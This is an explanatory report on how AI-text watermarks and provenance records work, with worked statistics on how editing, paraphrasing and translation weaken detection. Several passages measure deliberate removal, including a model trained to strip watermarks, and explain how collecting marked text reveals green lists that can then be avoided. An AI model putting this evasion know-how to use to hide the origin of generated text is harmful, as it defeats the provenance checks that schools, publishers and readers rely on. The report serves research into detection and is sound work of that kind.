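# Keeping provenance intact when AI outputs are edited, paraphrased or recombined

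## What does it mean for the provenance of an AI output to survive an edit?

The provenance of a piece of content is where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When text comes from such a model, people mostly want to know which model produced it and which company, or provider, ran the model. Attribution is the judgement that a particular model or provider produced or processed a piece of content.

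Editing makes AI outputs much harder to attribute, and people mostly want to edit them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, partly alone and partly by editing a chatbot's draft. When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the draft as it came. Some participants had reworked the draft's wording, while others had mostly added sentences of their own.

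Models also edit what people write. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing dominates work-related use of the chatbot. According to a summary of the study by Harvard's D3, a research institute, about two-thirds of those writing requests are for changes to existing text. A person and a model may therefore both have worked on a paragraph, in either order, before a stranger reads it. Provenance survives if some evidence still supports the attribution when the stranger reads the paragraph. How much evidence is needed depends on what the stranger wants to know.

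### Four questions in one

"Did AI write this?" can mean at least four things: whether a particular model produced these exact words, whether it had some part in them, what has changed since the model produced them, and who made the changes. A method that answers one of these questions well may not help with the others.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats whether a text comes from the model and whether its exact words are unchanged as separate questions. This distinction makes sense because a mark that stays detectable after someone changes a few words also stays detectable when one of those changes is an added "not" that reverses the meaning. Showing that the words are unchanged requires something that breaks when they change.

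Having some part in a text is a much weaker condition. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. If a woman writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every English word, though all the thinking was hers. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) reports on a form that a professional completed from an AI draft, in which 7.9% of the draft's answer text survived into the submission and made up 20.5% of the human's answers. Those two percentages describe the AI's part in the form better than a yes or a no would.

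A checker needs the original text or a list of the edits to find out what has changed. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) distinguishes tracing a text to its source from tracking the edits to it, and presents a watermark whose detector can return the passage the model first wrote. A teacher could then compare that passage with the student's version to decide whether the student had used AI in a permitted way.

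The text alone can hardly ever show who made a change, because a swapped adjective looks the same whoever swapped it, so someone has to record who made the change at the time. Voluntary disclosures are seldom that detailed. Xexéo (2026) observes in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that statements about AI use usually admit that AI was used but rarely explain where it was used or how anyone reviewed the result.

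Detecting that a text is machine-made is different from identifying which model made it, and detection can remain reliable after edits that make the model hard to identify. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested both on passages about financial risk. Identifying the model worked 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a rewrite in another style, while telling generated passages from human ones stayed close to perfect throughout. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of the watermark on its AI images, also says that even a reliable detector of AI content would not necessarily establish provenance.

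### A paragraph and a function

Suppose a chatbot writes a 200-token paragraph, roughly 150 English words, on why honeybees swarm. Various people then get hold of it.

- A beekeeper copies it into an email. The words are identical, but anything attached to the original file stays behind.
- The beekeeper's colleague trims the last three sentences, which leaves 130 tokens.
- An editor makes light changes to the full version: a dozen words and one wrong date.
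- A student paraphrases it. The facts and their order remain, but few of the original runs of words do.
- A translator puts it into Spanish, and no English wording remains.
- A reviewer quotes one sentence of 25 tokens.
- A journalist merges the whole paragraph into an article of 2,000 tokens, where it is a tenth of the text.

The 200-token figure comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a set of commitments AI companies can sign. The code exempts shorter texts from watermarking on the grounds that many of them cannot carry a mark with even basic reliability. The bee paragraph therefore starts at the threshold, and the trimmed and quoted versions fall below it.

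Suppose a coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, writes a function that adds up each customer's orders. A programmer then refactors it, changing its structure but not what it does. She renames the variables, splits the function in two and replaces a loop with a call to a library. The text now has little in common with what the agent wrote. The function was also harder to watermark in the first place because, as Anthropic points out, code often has to be exact, and a watermark can only be placed where the model has a real choice about what to write.

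### Four ways to keep provenance

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the content itself. For text, the provider uses a secret key to choose between words that would work about equally well, and anyone with the key can later check whether the choices fit it. The checker needs enough of the text and either the key or access to a service that holds it, but doesn't need the original output or the model. Copying the text preserves the pattern, but each replaced word removes some of the evidence.

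A provider can instead keep a record of what its model produced. The European Commission's code distinguishes logging, which stores the text verbatim, from fingerprinting, which stores a compact description that can still match an altered copy. Keeping a record works even where the model had no choice of words, as with much software code. But the record must still exist when someone checks the text, and whoever holds it must be willing to search it. Under the Commission's code, providers should keep records only for a limited time and then delete them, and a record is not sufficient on its own.

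The signed history is a C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) manifest, known publicly as Content Credentials, which is attached to a file and records its origin and edits. The signature lets a checker confirm who issued the record and whether the file still matches it. Each program that supports the format can add an entry, so the manifest can show what changed and whose software changed it. The checker needs the file with its manifest still attached, and a reason to trust the signer. The bee paragraph in a chat window has no file to attach a manifest to. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) objects more generally that people can easily alter metadata or separate it from the content, and concludes that a mark meant to withstand removal has to be in the content itself.

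The last approach is a cryptographic proof that an edit was of a permitted kind. Suppose an AI provider signs a picture and a newspaper crops it, so that the signature no longer matches. The newspaper can compute a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement is that the published picture is a crop of one with a valid signature. A reader can check this with the cropped picture, the proof and the provider's public key, without seeing what the newspaper cut away. The newspaper must have the signed original to make the proof. Researchers developed the technique mainly for images, where cropping and resizing have exact definitions, unlike a fair paraphrase of a text.

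### What a detector's verdict is worth

A watermark detector gives each text a score and flags the text as marked if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of marked texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. Raising the threshold tends to lower both rates.

Researchers often sum up a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a random marked text scores above a random unmarked one. Suppose three marked texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three unmarked texts score 5, 2 and 1. The marked text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the threshold at 6, this detector catches two of the three marked texts and raises no false alarms. With the threshold at 3, it catches all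 three but also flags one unmarked text. A school deciding whether to accuse a student should care about the rate of false alarms at the threshold it uses, which the AUC does not show.

A detector's error rates also depend on the texts used to test it. Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for machine style rather than a watermark, had an AUC of 99.8% or better in tests described by Chicago Booth, a business school. The research group Epoch AI found that Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and missed none of 297 AI passages written from simple prompts. It missed 25 of 99 passages in which the models imitated particular scientists' styles.

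The share of AI text in the pool also matters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. An audit it cites put the figure for American newspaper articles in summer 2025 at roughly 9%. The share carrying a watermark that only one company uses will be smaller, say 1%. The table shows the results for a hypothetical detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, applied to 10,000 texts from each pool.

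| Share of target texts in the pool | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,160 | 76 | 97% |
| 9% | 810 | 91 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector is the same in every row, but in the last one a positive result is correct only about half the time. Editing makes this worse. If everyone paraphrases and the true positive rate drops to 50%, the last pool yields 50 correct flags and the same 99 false ones, so the chance that a flag is correct falls to 34%.

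### Why a missing mark proves nothing

The same arithmetic applies to unflagged texts. In the 24% pool, the detector above leaves 7,764 texts unflagged, of which 240 (3%) are AI texts, so a negative result seems informative. If heavy rewriting cuts the true positive rate to 10%, the unflagged texts include 2,160 AI texts out of 9,684, or 22%. The chance was already 24% before running the detector, so the checker learns almost nothing from a negative result.

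Not every AI text carries a mark to begin with. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists reasons why a text from Claude might show none. An older model may have written it before marking began. The passage may be very short, or someone may have edited, paraphrased or translated it, or mixed it into other writing. With files, re-saving or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. Text from another company's model would not match Claude's key. A blank result could therefore mean that a person wrote the text, that a different model did, or that Claude did and someone then edited it. Evidence of human authorship has to come from elsewhere, such as saved drafts.

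### Ordinary edits and deliberate removal

A mark is robust if it is still detected after a stated kind and amount of editing. Who does the editing matters a great deal. The journalist with the bee paragraph does not care about the mark and stops when the prose reads well. Someone who wants to remove the mark can keep trying different rewrites to find the one that damages it most.

The European Commission's code requires signatories to test their marks against both typical processing, which includes word substitution, paraphrasing and translation cycles, and malicious behaviour, which includes attempts to copy, remove or modify the marks. These categories can overlap, since a student may paraphrase an essay in the same way to improve it or to hide where it came from. The average rate at which marks survive ordinary paraphrasing is a fair forecast for people who paraphrase for ordinary reasons,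 but it can greatly overestimate survival when someone looks for the paraphrase most likely to remove the mark.

Most experiments measure average detection rates. For example, Feng and colleagues generated 500 texts per setting, ran a fixed paraphrasing program and a fixed translation program over them, and counted how many the detector still caught. Cryptographers use a stricter standard. Lin and colleagues call a watermark robust only if no efficient attacker can produce a text that is close to a marked one and escapes detection, even if the attacker collects marked outputs and queries the detector. This definition covers deliberate removal, but only when the edited text still counts as close to the marked one. Their construction measures closeness by substitutions, so its guarantee covers an attacker who replaces a limited number of symbols, but not a colleague who innocently deletes a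 few words from the middle of the bee paragraph.

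## How does a text watermark work, and why does it survive light editing?

A language model gives every token a probability of coming next, and the software around the model draws one at random. Text watermarks change that draw without changing the model. They use a pseudorandom function, a calculation that always returns the same number for the same input, but whose results look random to anyone without the secret key.

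*Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), the French AI company Mistral's paper on its own watermark, explains the idea with coin tosses. If someone generates heads and tails from a secret number, the sequence looks like fair tosses. Anyone who knows the number can generate the sequence again and check whether the tosses match. A real coin would match twelve of them by luck once in 4,096 tries.

For text, the function takes the key and the context, which is the last few tokens. Those tokens remain in the finished text, so a detector with the key can recompute the numbers at each position.

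### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the function to label every token in the vocabulary green or red before the model picks each token, based on the key and the previous token. In the strict version, the model may only pick green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, someone writing without the key will pick a green token about half the time, so an all-green text of even a dozen words is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

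The strict version can't produce "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red, even though it is almost always the next word. The soft version instead adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token before the scores become probabilities. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. But if "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, the model still picks it 99.3% of the time.

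The detector counts the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Suppose a 200-token text is 75% green and γ is 0.5. Chance would give 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of 7.07, and the text has 150, so z is about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. In their own tests, marked texts of about 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green ones, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

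This scheme changes the model's average output. Suppose the next word can only be one of two, the first with a probability of 90% and the second with 10%, and δ = 2. If both words have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. If only the first is green, its probability rises to 98.5%. If only the second is green, the first word's probability falls to 55%. Averaged over the four equally likely colourings, the first word's probability falls from 90% to 83%.

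### Aaronson's keyed sampling

A watermark can leave a pattern without shifting the averages. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a method he had developed while on leave at OpenAI. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper about a watermark built on Aaronson's method, gives the exact rule. For each candidate token, the software uses the key, the context and the token itself to compute a number R between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate.

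*Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) gives an example in which the next word is "table", "mat" or "chair". vLLM is open-source software for running language models. The probabilities below come from the paper, and the values of R are made up.

| Word | Probability p | Keyed number R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| mat | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| chair | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

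Although "mat" is three times as likely, "table" wins here because its keyed number is so high. In another context the keyed numbers would be different, and "mat" would usually win. Over 20,000 random repetitions, Rialland and colleagues got very nearly the original probabilities of 18%, 57% and 25%.

Choosing the word with the largest R^(1/p) selects each word with probability p, averaged over the random values of R. This works because −ln R has the same distribution as the waiting time, in minutes, for a random event that occurs once a minute on average. Dividing −ln R by p gives the waiting time for an event that occurs p times a minute on average. The word with the largest R^(1/p) has the shortest wait, and the chance that a given word's event comes first is its share of the total rate. The rates are the words' probabilities, which add up to 1, so each word's share is p.

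To detect the mark, the checker recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1−R). In unmarked text R is random, so each token adds 1 on average. In marked text the winning tokens tend to have high R, so they add more. "Table" in the example adds 2.3. If the model had two equally likely words to choose from at every step, the average would be 1.5 per token. A 200-token marked text would then score about 300, while unmarked text of that length scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The marked score is again about 7.1 standard deviations above chance.

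The main drawback is that the same prompt with the same key always produces the same text, so a user who asks for a second version gets the first one again.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text preserves the model's token probabilities on average but leaves some randomness in the choice of each token.

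The software uses the key and the last four tokens to produce a seed, which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. It then draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. They are compared in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. The winners go on to the next round, where each token has a new 0 or 1, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token in the text.

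Suppose that in a single round with the same three words, "table" and "chair" have a 1 and "mat" has a 0. "Mat" can then win only if both contestants are "mat", which happens 0.57 × 0.57 = 32% of the time. If the 0s and 1s are swapped, "mat" wins if at least one contestant is "mat", which happens 82% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so "mat" wins 57% of the time on average, the same as its original probability in the model.

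Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running every round literally would take more than a billion contestants for each token, but Feng and colleagues give a formula that avoids this. If q is the total probability of the words with a 1, each round multiplies the probability of those words by 2 − q and the probability of the others by 1 − q. The software can apply this 30 times and then draw once.

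The detector averages the tokens' 0s and 1s over all the rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Each extra round helps less than the one before, because every round reduces the choice left at that token.

The averages stay exact only if each match has two contestants. With more, the mark is stronger but the probabilities shift. Google tested the two-contestant version on live traffic, comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant.

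### What an edit does to the score

In all three schemes, the score is a sum or an average over positions, and the result at each position depends only on the token there and the few before it. Replacing a word therefore spoils the result only for that word and the next few, whose context now includes the wrong token. Deleting or inserting a word also does only local damage, since the contexts line up again a few tokens later. Aaronson gave the same reason for expecting his watermark to survive a few insertions and deletions or a change in the order of some sentences. He did not expect it to survive a paraphrase by another AI.

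Suppose 20% of the tokens in the 200-token green-list example, which has a z of 7.1, are replaced at random. If each colouring depends on one preceding token, a position keeps its signal only when both tokens are original, which has a probability of 0.8² = 64%. The excess of 50 green tokens shrinks to 32, and z falls to about 4.5. If each colouring depends on four preceding tokens, five tokens in a row have to be original, so only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the signal remains and z falls to about 2.3.

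A longer text can make up for the loss. In this example, the average z is half the remaining share of the signal times the square root of the text's length, so if that share halves, the text must be four times as long to give the same average z.

| Preceding tokens used | Signal left after replacing 20% | Average z at 200 tokens | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no edits | 100% | 7.1 | 64 |
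| 1 | 64% | 4.5 | 156 |
| 2 | 51% | 3.6 | 244 |
| 3 | 41% | 2.9 | 381 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.3 | 596 |

Replacing a fifth of the tokens is fairly heavy editing. The editor who changed a dozen words and a date in the 200-token paragraph about honeybees replaced around 13 tokens, or 6.5%. With the same starting score, z would fall to about 6.2 for a one-token context and 5.1 for a four-token context, both well above the threshold. Similarly, when Kirchenbauer and colleagues had another model replace 10% of the words in their marked texts, the AUC fell by only 0.01.

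These calculations assume that every token carries the same amount of signal, that each edit swaps exactly one token for another, that a spoiled position is green half the time, and that the edits fall at random. The last assumption matters a lot. With a context four tokens long, forty replacements scattered over the text spoil two-thirds of the positions, while forty in a single block spoil only the block and the four tokens after it, leaving 78% of the signal and a z of about 5.5. People who rewrite one sentence and leave the next alone are closer to the second case.

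The z values are also averages, and individual texts vary by about one point either way. When the average is 4.5, roughly 70% of the edited texts still exceed the threshold of 4. When it is 2.3, about 5% do. At the lengths in the last column, the average equals the threshold, so only about half of the texts would exceed it. A school or publisher that wanted to catch nearly all of them would need considerably more text.

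### Short and long contexts

From these numbers one might conclude that the context should always be a single token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two reasons for using more.

The pattern is easier to learn when the context is short. With a one-token context, the same words are green every time "the" comes before them, so someone who collects enough marked text can work out which words follow "the" unusually often. Working out every list by brute force, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would take about 2.5 billion tokens of text, though the lists for common words would take far fewer. A four-token context would take about 3 × 10²³. Someone who knows the lists can avoid the green words or write text that passes as marked.

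Short contexts also recur more often. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence, which could produce a false positive. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once. Repetition also causes trouble during generation, because the same context always produces the same keyed numbers and can push the model into a loop. To prevent this, SynthID-Text turns the watermark off wherever a four-token context has already occurred in the response.

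For ordinary green lists, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a context of two or three tokens. SynthID-Text uses four, as vLLM does by default, and TextSeal uses three. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also propose softening the trade-off by making a token's colour depend on the token itself and one of the preceding h tokens, picked by the key. Changing a token then disturbs each of the next h positions with probability 1/h, so an edit does about the same damage however large h is.

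Feng and colleagues use the trade-off by putting two marks in the same text. The first has a one-token context and survives edits. The second uses everything written so far as its context, so changing a single word breaks it from that point on.

### When only one word is right

Unlike in the examples so far, the model sometimes has no real choice of next token. In Anthropic's example, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Under a soft green list, δ is too small to overturn that word's lead. Under Aaronson's rule, a candidate with a probability close to 1 wins whatever its keyed number is. In SynthID-Text's tournament, all the contestants are "Mathematica". The word is the same with or without the watermark, so it gives the detector no evidence.

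Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread across possible next tokens. It is high when many words would fit and close to zero when one word is nearly certain, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia".

Most of the failures in the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues were due to low entropy. When they set aside the quarter of the texts with the lowest entropy, the detector found the watermark in all of the remaining 375. The failures included a sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format, and a news story that the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word. The news story had a z-score of −1.13, slightly below the 0 expected by chance.

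Editing weakens a watermark more when the text contains many forced words. Suppose half the tokens in the earlier example had only one possible value. The text would then be 62.5% green, z would be 3.5 at 200 tokens, and an unedited text would need 256 tokens for z to average 4. After someone replaced 20% of the tokens, it would need 625 with a one-token context and nearly 2,400 with a four-token context. Edits can therefore make the watermark in a short encyclopedia entry undetectable when they would hardly affect the one in an opinion column of the same length.

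Entropy also varies between models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. The 98.4% detection rate for green lists came from OPT-1.3B, a small model released in 2022. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI, and detected 63.3% of the marked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The gap isn't due to entropy alone, because those answers averaged only about 150 tokens and the two tests used different watermarks and thresholds.

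### Refinements from 2026

TextSeal keeps Aaronson's rule but addresses its repeated outputs and the tokens that carry little signal. To reduce repetition, it uses two keys, picking the second with a probability of 10% at each token and the first otherwise. Two runs of the same prompt soon use different keys at some token and can diverge from there. Each key on its own preserves the model's average probabilities, so switching between them does too.

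The detector can't determine which key produced a given token, so it computes the score under both and adds them, weighting the first key 0.9 and the second 0.1. This reduces accuracy somewhat because the unused key contributes only noise. With these weights, the detector keeps about 91% of the z-score it would have with a single key, and text about a fifth longer would make up the loss. An even split between the keys would give more variety but keep only 71%.

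For the uneven signal, TextSeal gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice. The weight of a token is

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H is the entropy at that token, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. "Mathematica" would get a weight near 0.1 and an adjective with many possible substitutes a weight near 1. The forced tokens then add less noise to the total.

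A plain detector needs only the key and the text, but weighting by entropy also requires a language model to estimate the entropy. Sander and colleagues compared several models for this. Without weighting, unmarked text would reach the typical marked text's score by chance about once in 63,000 times. With entropy estimates from the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the texts, the figure was about one in 160 million, but the detector needed 50 gigabytes of graphics memory. A compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters gave about one in 1.6 million and needed 1.4 gigabytes. They also ran the detector with the small model on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded the limits they set.

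Mistral's scheme also uses Aaronson's rule. The company holds several sets of keys, called keyrings, and its software secretly picks one for each request, so the same prompt can produce different texts. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested choosing among several keys to make green lists harder to learn. They pointed out that a detector then has to test every key and set a stricter threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false match. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, sorts tokens by probability and weights them accordingly. Mistral reports that TextOrca catches 91–95% of marked responses of 256 tokens at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and has checked the method's mathematical guarantees in the proof language Lean.

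It is hard to say which of these watermarks is the most detectable, because each developer ran its own comparison with its own settings. Dathathri and colleagues found their tournament easier to detect than Aaronson's rule, especially when the model had little choice. Sander and colleagues found TextSeal easier to detect than SynthID-Text for the same variety of output, and Mistral puts its own scheme ahead of both. Google generally used thirty tournament rounds, for instance, while Sander and colleagues used ten in their main tests. They also scored SynthID-Text with a simple average, because Google's trained detector has no guaranteed false positive rate.

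A better detector gives a watermarked text a higher score before editing, but how much of that signal an edit removes still depends on the length of the context. TextSeal uses a three-token context, so replacing a fifth of the tokens at random leaves about 41% of the positions intact, whichever keys and weights the detector uses.

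## How much of a watermark is left after paraphrase or translation?

The examples so far replaced a fifth of a text's tokens at random. A paraphrase replaces many more but leaves some phrases unchanged. Anyone who rewrites the honeybee paragraph will probably keep "the old queen", because there are few other ways to say it. Only these unchanged phrases still carry a token watermark, and their signal tends to be weak, because when a phrase is hard to paraphrase, the model that wrote it often had few alternatives too. How much signal remains depends on the paraphraser, so researchers measure it by paraphrasing watermarked texts and running the detector again.

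### The 2023 dispute

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewrites whole paragraphs, lightly or heavily. Krishna and colleagues ran it on 300-token texts with a green-list watermark and held the detector's false positive rate at 1%. The detector caught all of the unedited texts, 97% of them after the lightest rewording and 57% after the heaviest, which also reordered the content. The detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for machine style as Pangram does, fell from 70% to 5%. Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers search stored records of their outputs instead, which the next section covers.

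Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who invented green lists, replied the same year in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They argued that paraphrases keep fragments of the original, so evidence of the watermark builds up as the text gets longer. After people had thoroughly paraphrased watermarked texts, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

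The two findings are compatible. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a z of about 4.3. Reaching that z at 800 tokens means that about 30% of the signal survived, by the formula from the simplified green-list example. The same 30% in a 300-token text gives a z of 2.6, slightly above the 2.3 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would then catch about 61% of such texts, close to the 57% that Krishna and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because one study used human paraphrasers and the other a machine, but it suggests that the researchers disagreed mainly about how much text a checker can expect to have.

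Watermarks in short texts are hard to detect after paraphrase. If 30% of the signal survives in the student's paraphrase of the 200-token honeybee paragraph, the detector has about a 42% chance of catching it at a false positive rate of 1%. At the stricter threshold of z = 4, the chance is about 3%.

### Newer watermarks

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tested SynthID-Text on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, not on Gemini itself. Before editing, the detector made no mistakes in distinguishing 200 marked texts of 200 tokens from 200 human ones. After each kind of edit, they picked the threshold that best balanced catches against false alarms, so the false positive rate varies between rows in the table below. The last column shows an estimate of what the detector would catch at a 1% false positive rate, assuming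 the scores of marked and unmarked texts both follow bell curves of the same width.

| Edit | True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for a nominal 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Synonyms for a nominal 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% | 66% |
| Light paraphrase | 92% | 12.5% | 59% |
| Light paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% | 37% |
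| Into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% | 55% |
| Into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% | 13% |

The detector caught 89.5% of reordered paraphrases, but it also flagged almost one human text in four. The bell-curve assumption seems reasonable for that row of the table, since it predicts an AUC of 0.92 and Han and colleagues measured 0.91. The estimates are still rough because results from 200 texts can be noisy. For an even lighter paraphrase than the one in the table, the estimated detection rate was slightly worse, at 52%.

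The results seem to overstate how well the watermark survives synonym substitution. SynthID-Text uses a four-token context, so replacing 70% of the tokens at random would leave only about 0.2% of positions intact and erase the watermark, yet the AUC stayed above 0.94. The software probably changed far fewer than 70% of the words, because it hid one word at a time and filled the gap with a language model's most probable word, which is often the original.

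A single paraphrase also greatly weakens other watermarks from 2026. One, described in *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026), is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The model's owner trains three secret experts to favour a fixed quarter of the vocabulary. To check a text, the owner runs it through the model again, finds the positions where those experts were active and counts the favoured tokens that follow. The watermark is in the model's weights, so it remains if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere.

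With 300-token texts and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.3% of unedited texts from OLMoE and 91.6% from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. After one paraphrase by a model from another family, the detector caught 34.9% of the OLMoE texts and 57.0% of the DeepSeek texts. The paraphrases kept much of the meaning. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, they scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. The detection rates after paraphrase may be lower than an ordinary sampling watermark would achieve, because paraphrasing both removes favoured tokens and changes which experts are active when the owner reruns the text.

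Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, studied watermarks that need no access to the model. Someone instructs the model in the prompt to favour certain words, to favour words that start with certain letters, or to make the first letters of its sentences spell a secret string. The machine-learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 to look for AI-written peer reviews and flagged 795 reviews, about 1%. Most models follow such instructions unreliably, so Liu and colleagues trained one, Qwen3-14B, to follow them well. They then edited its answers of up to 600 tokens and measured the AUC.

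| Mark | Unedited | One paraphrase | Two | Three | Into French and back | Summarised, then expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | 0.993 | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.757 |
| Favoured first letters | 0.999 | 0.897 | 0.962 | 0.872 | 0.977 | 0.887 |
| Sentence acrostic | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.796 | 0.979 | 0.597 |

Extra rounds of paraphrasing weakened the watermarks surprisingly little. For two of them, the AUC rose in the second round, so the damage doesn't always accumulate. One reason these marks survive may be that a favoured word counts whatever words come before it, unlike in a scheme with a four-token context. The acrostic depends on where sentences begin, and it nearly disappeared when the text was rewritten from a summary.

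These AUCs make the marks look sturdier than they would be in use. In a separate set of results, Liu and colleagues report detection at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught at least 94% of answers with each type of mark before paraphrasing, but afterwards it caught only 45% of those with favoured words, 63% of those with favoured first letters and 61% of those with acrostics.

### Why the results differ

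Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when their detection rates are compared at the same false positive rate. At 1%, detection rates after one paraphrase were 57% with DIPPER's heaviest rewriting in 2023, 35% and 57% for the mixture-of-experts mark, and 45% to 63% for the marks set by instruction. The estimates for SynthID-Text after light paraphrasing are similar, at 37% to 59%. Without the false positive rates, "89.5% detected" in one study and "34.9% detected" in another would seem to contradict each other.

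The remaining differences have several causes, including text length and the number of preceding tokens each watermark depends on. In 2023, DIPPER's lightest rewording left 97% of green-list texts detectable, while a similarly gentle use of the same program did far more damage to SynthID-Text. The green-list texts were 1.5 times as long, and each token's colour depended only on the token before it. If a paraphrase keeps 85% of the tokens, scattered at random, a watermark with a one-token context keeps 72% of its signal and one with a four-token context keeps 44%. Together with the difference in length, that would make SynthID-Text's z-score half that of the green-list watermark, even if both started out equally strong.

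The detector for the mixture-of-experts watermark identifies only about half of 100-token watermarked texts even before anyone edits them, so it has almost no chance of identifying a paraphrased email of that length.

"Paraphrase" can mean anything from swapping a few adjectives to rebuilding every sentence, so Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *CORE-BREW*, recommend testing watermarks over a range of edit strengths. They also try to make the watermark sturdier by encoding a hidden message with an error-correcting code, so a detector can still read it when some bits are wrong. Their watermark generally withstood edits and paraphrasing better than the earlier scheme it extends, but the detector needs the original model or a similar one to work out which positions carry no signal.

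Finally, a removal rate means little unless the study also measures how much of the text's content survived. Liu and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to remove watermarks. More than 97% of its rewrites escaped detection, but many had lost substantial points from the original answer. When they counted only rewrites that lost at most one or two minor details, the rate fell to between 26% and 38%, depending on the watermark. Under a stricter standard, the specialised model was no better at escaping detection than an ordinary paraphrase. The student with the honeybee essay needs the facts to stay right, so the 97% figure would greatly overstate the chance of escaping detection in that case.

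### A new language replaces every token

In a Spanish version of the honeybee paragraph, "queen" becomes "reina" and "hive" becomes "colmena". These are different tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the secret key gives them colours or numbers unrelated to those of the English words. A Spanish token is therefore green about as often as it would be in unmarked text. A name, a number or a term such as "Apis mellifera" may stay the same, but the words before it usually change.

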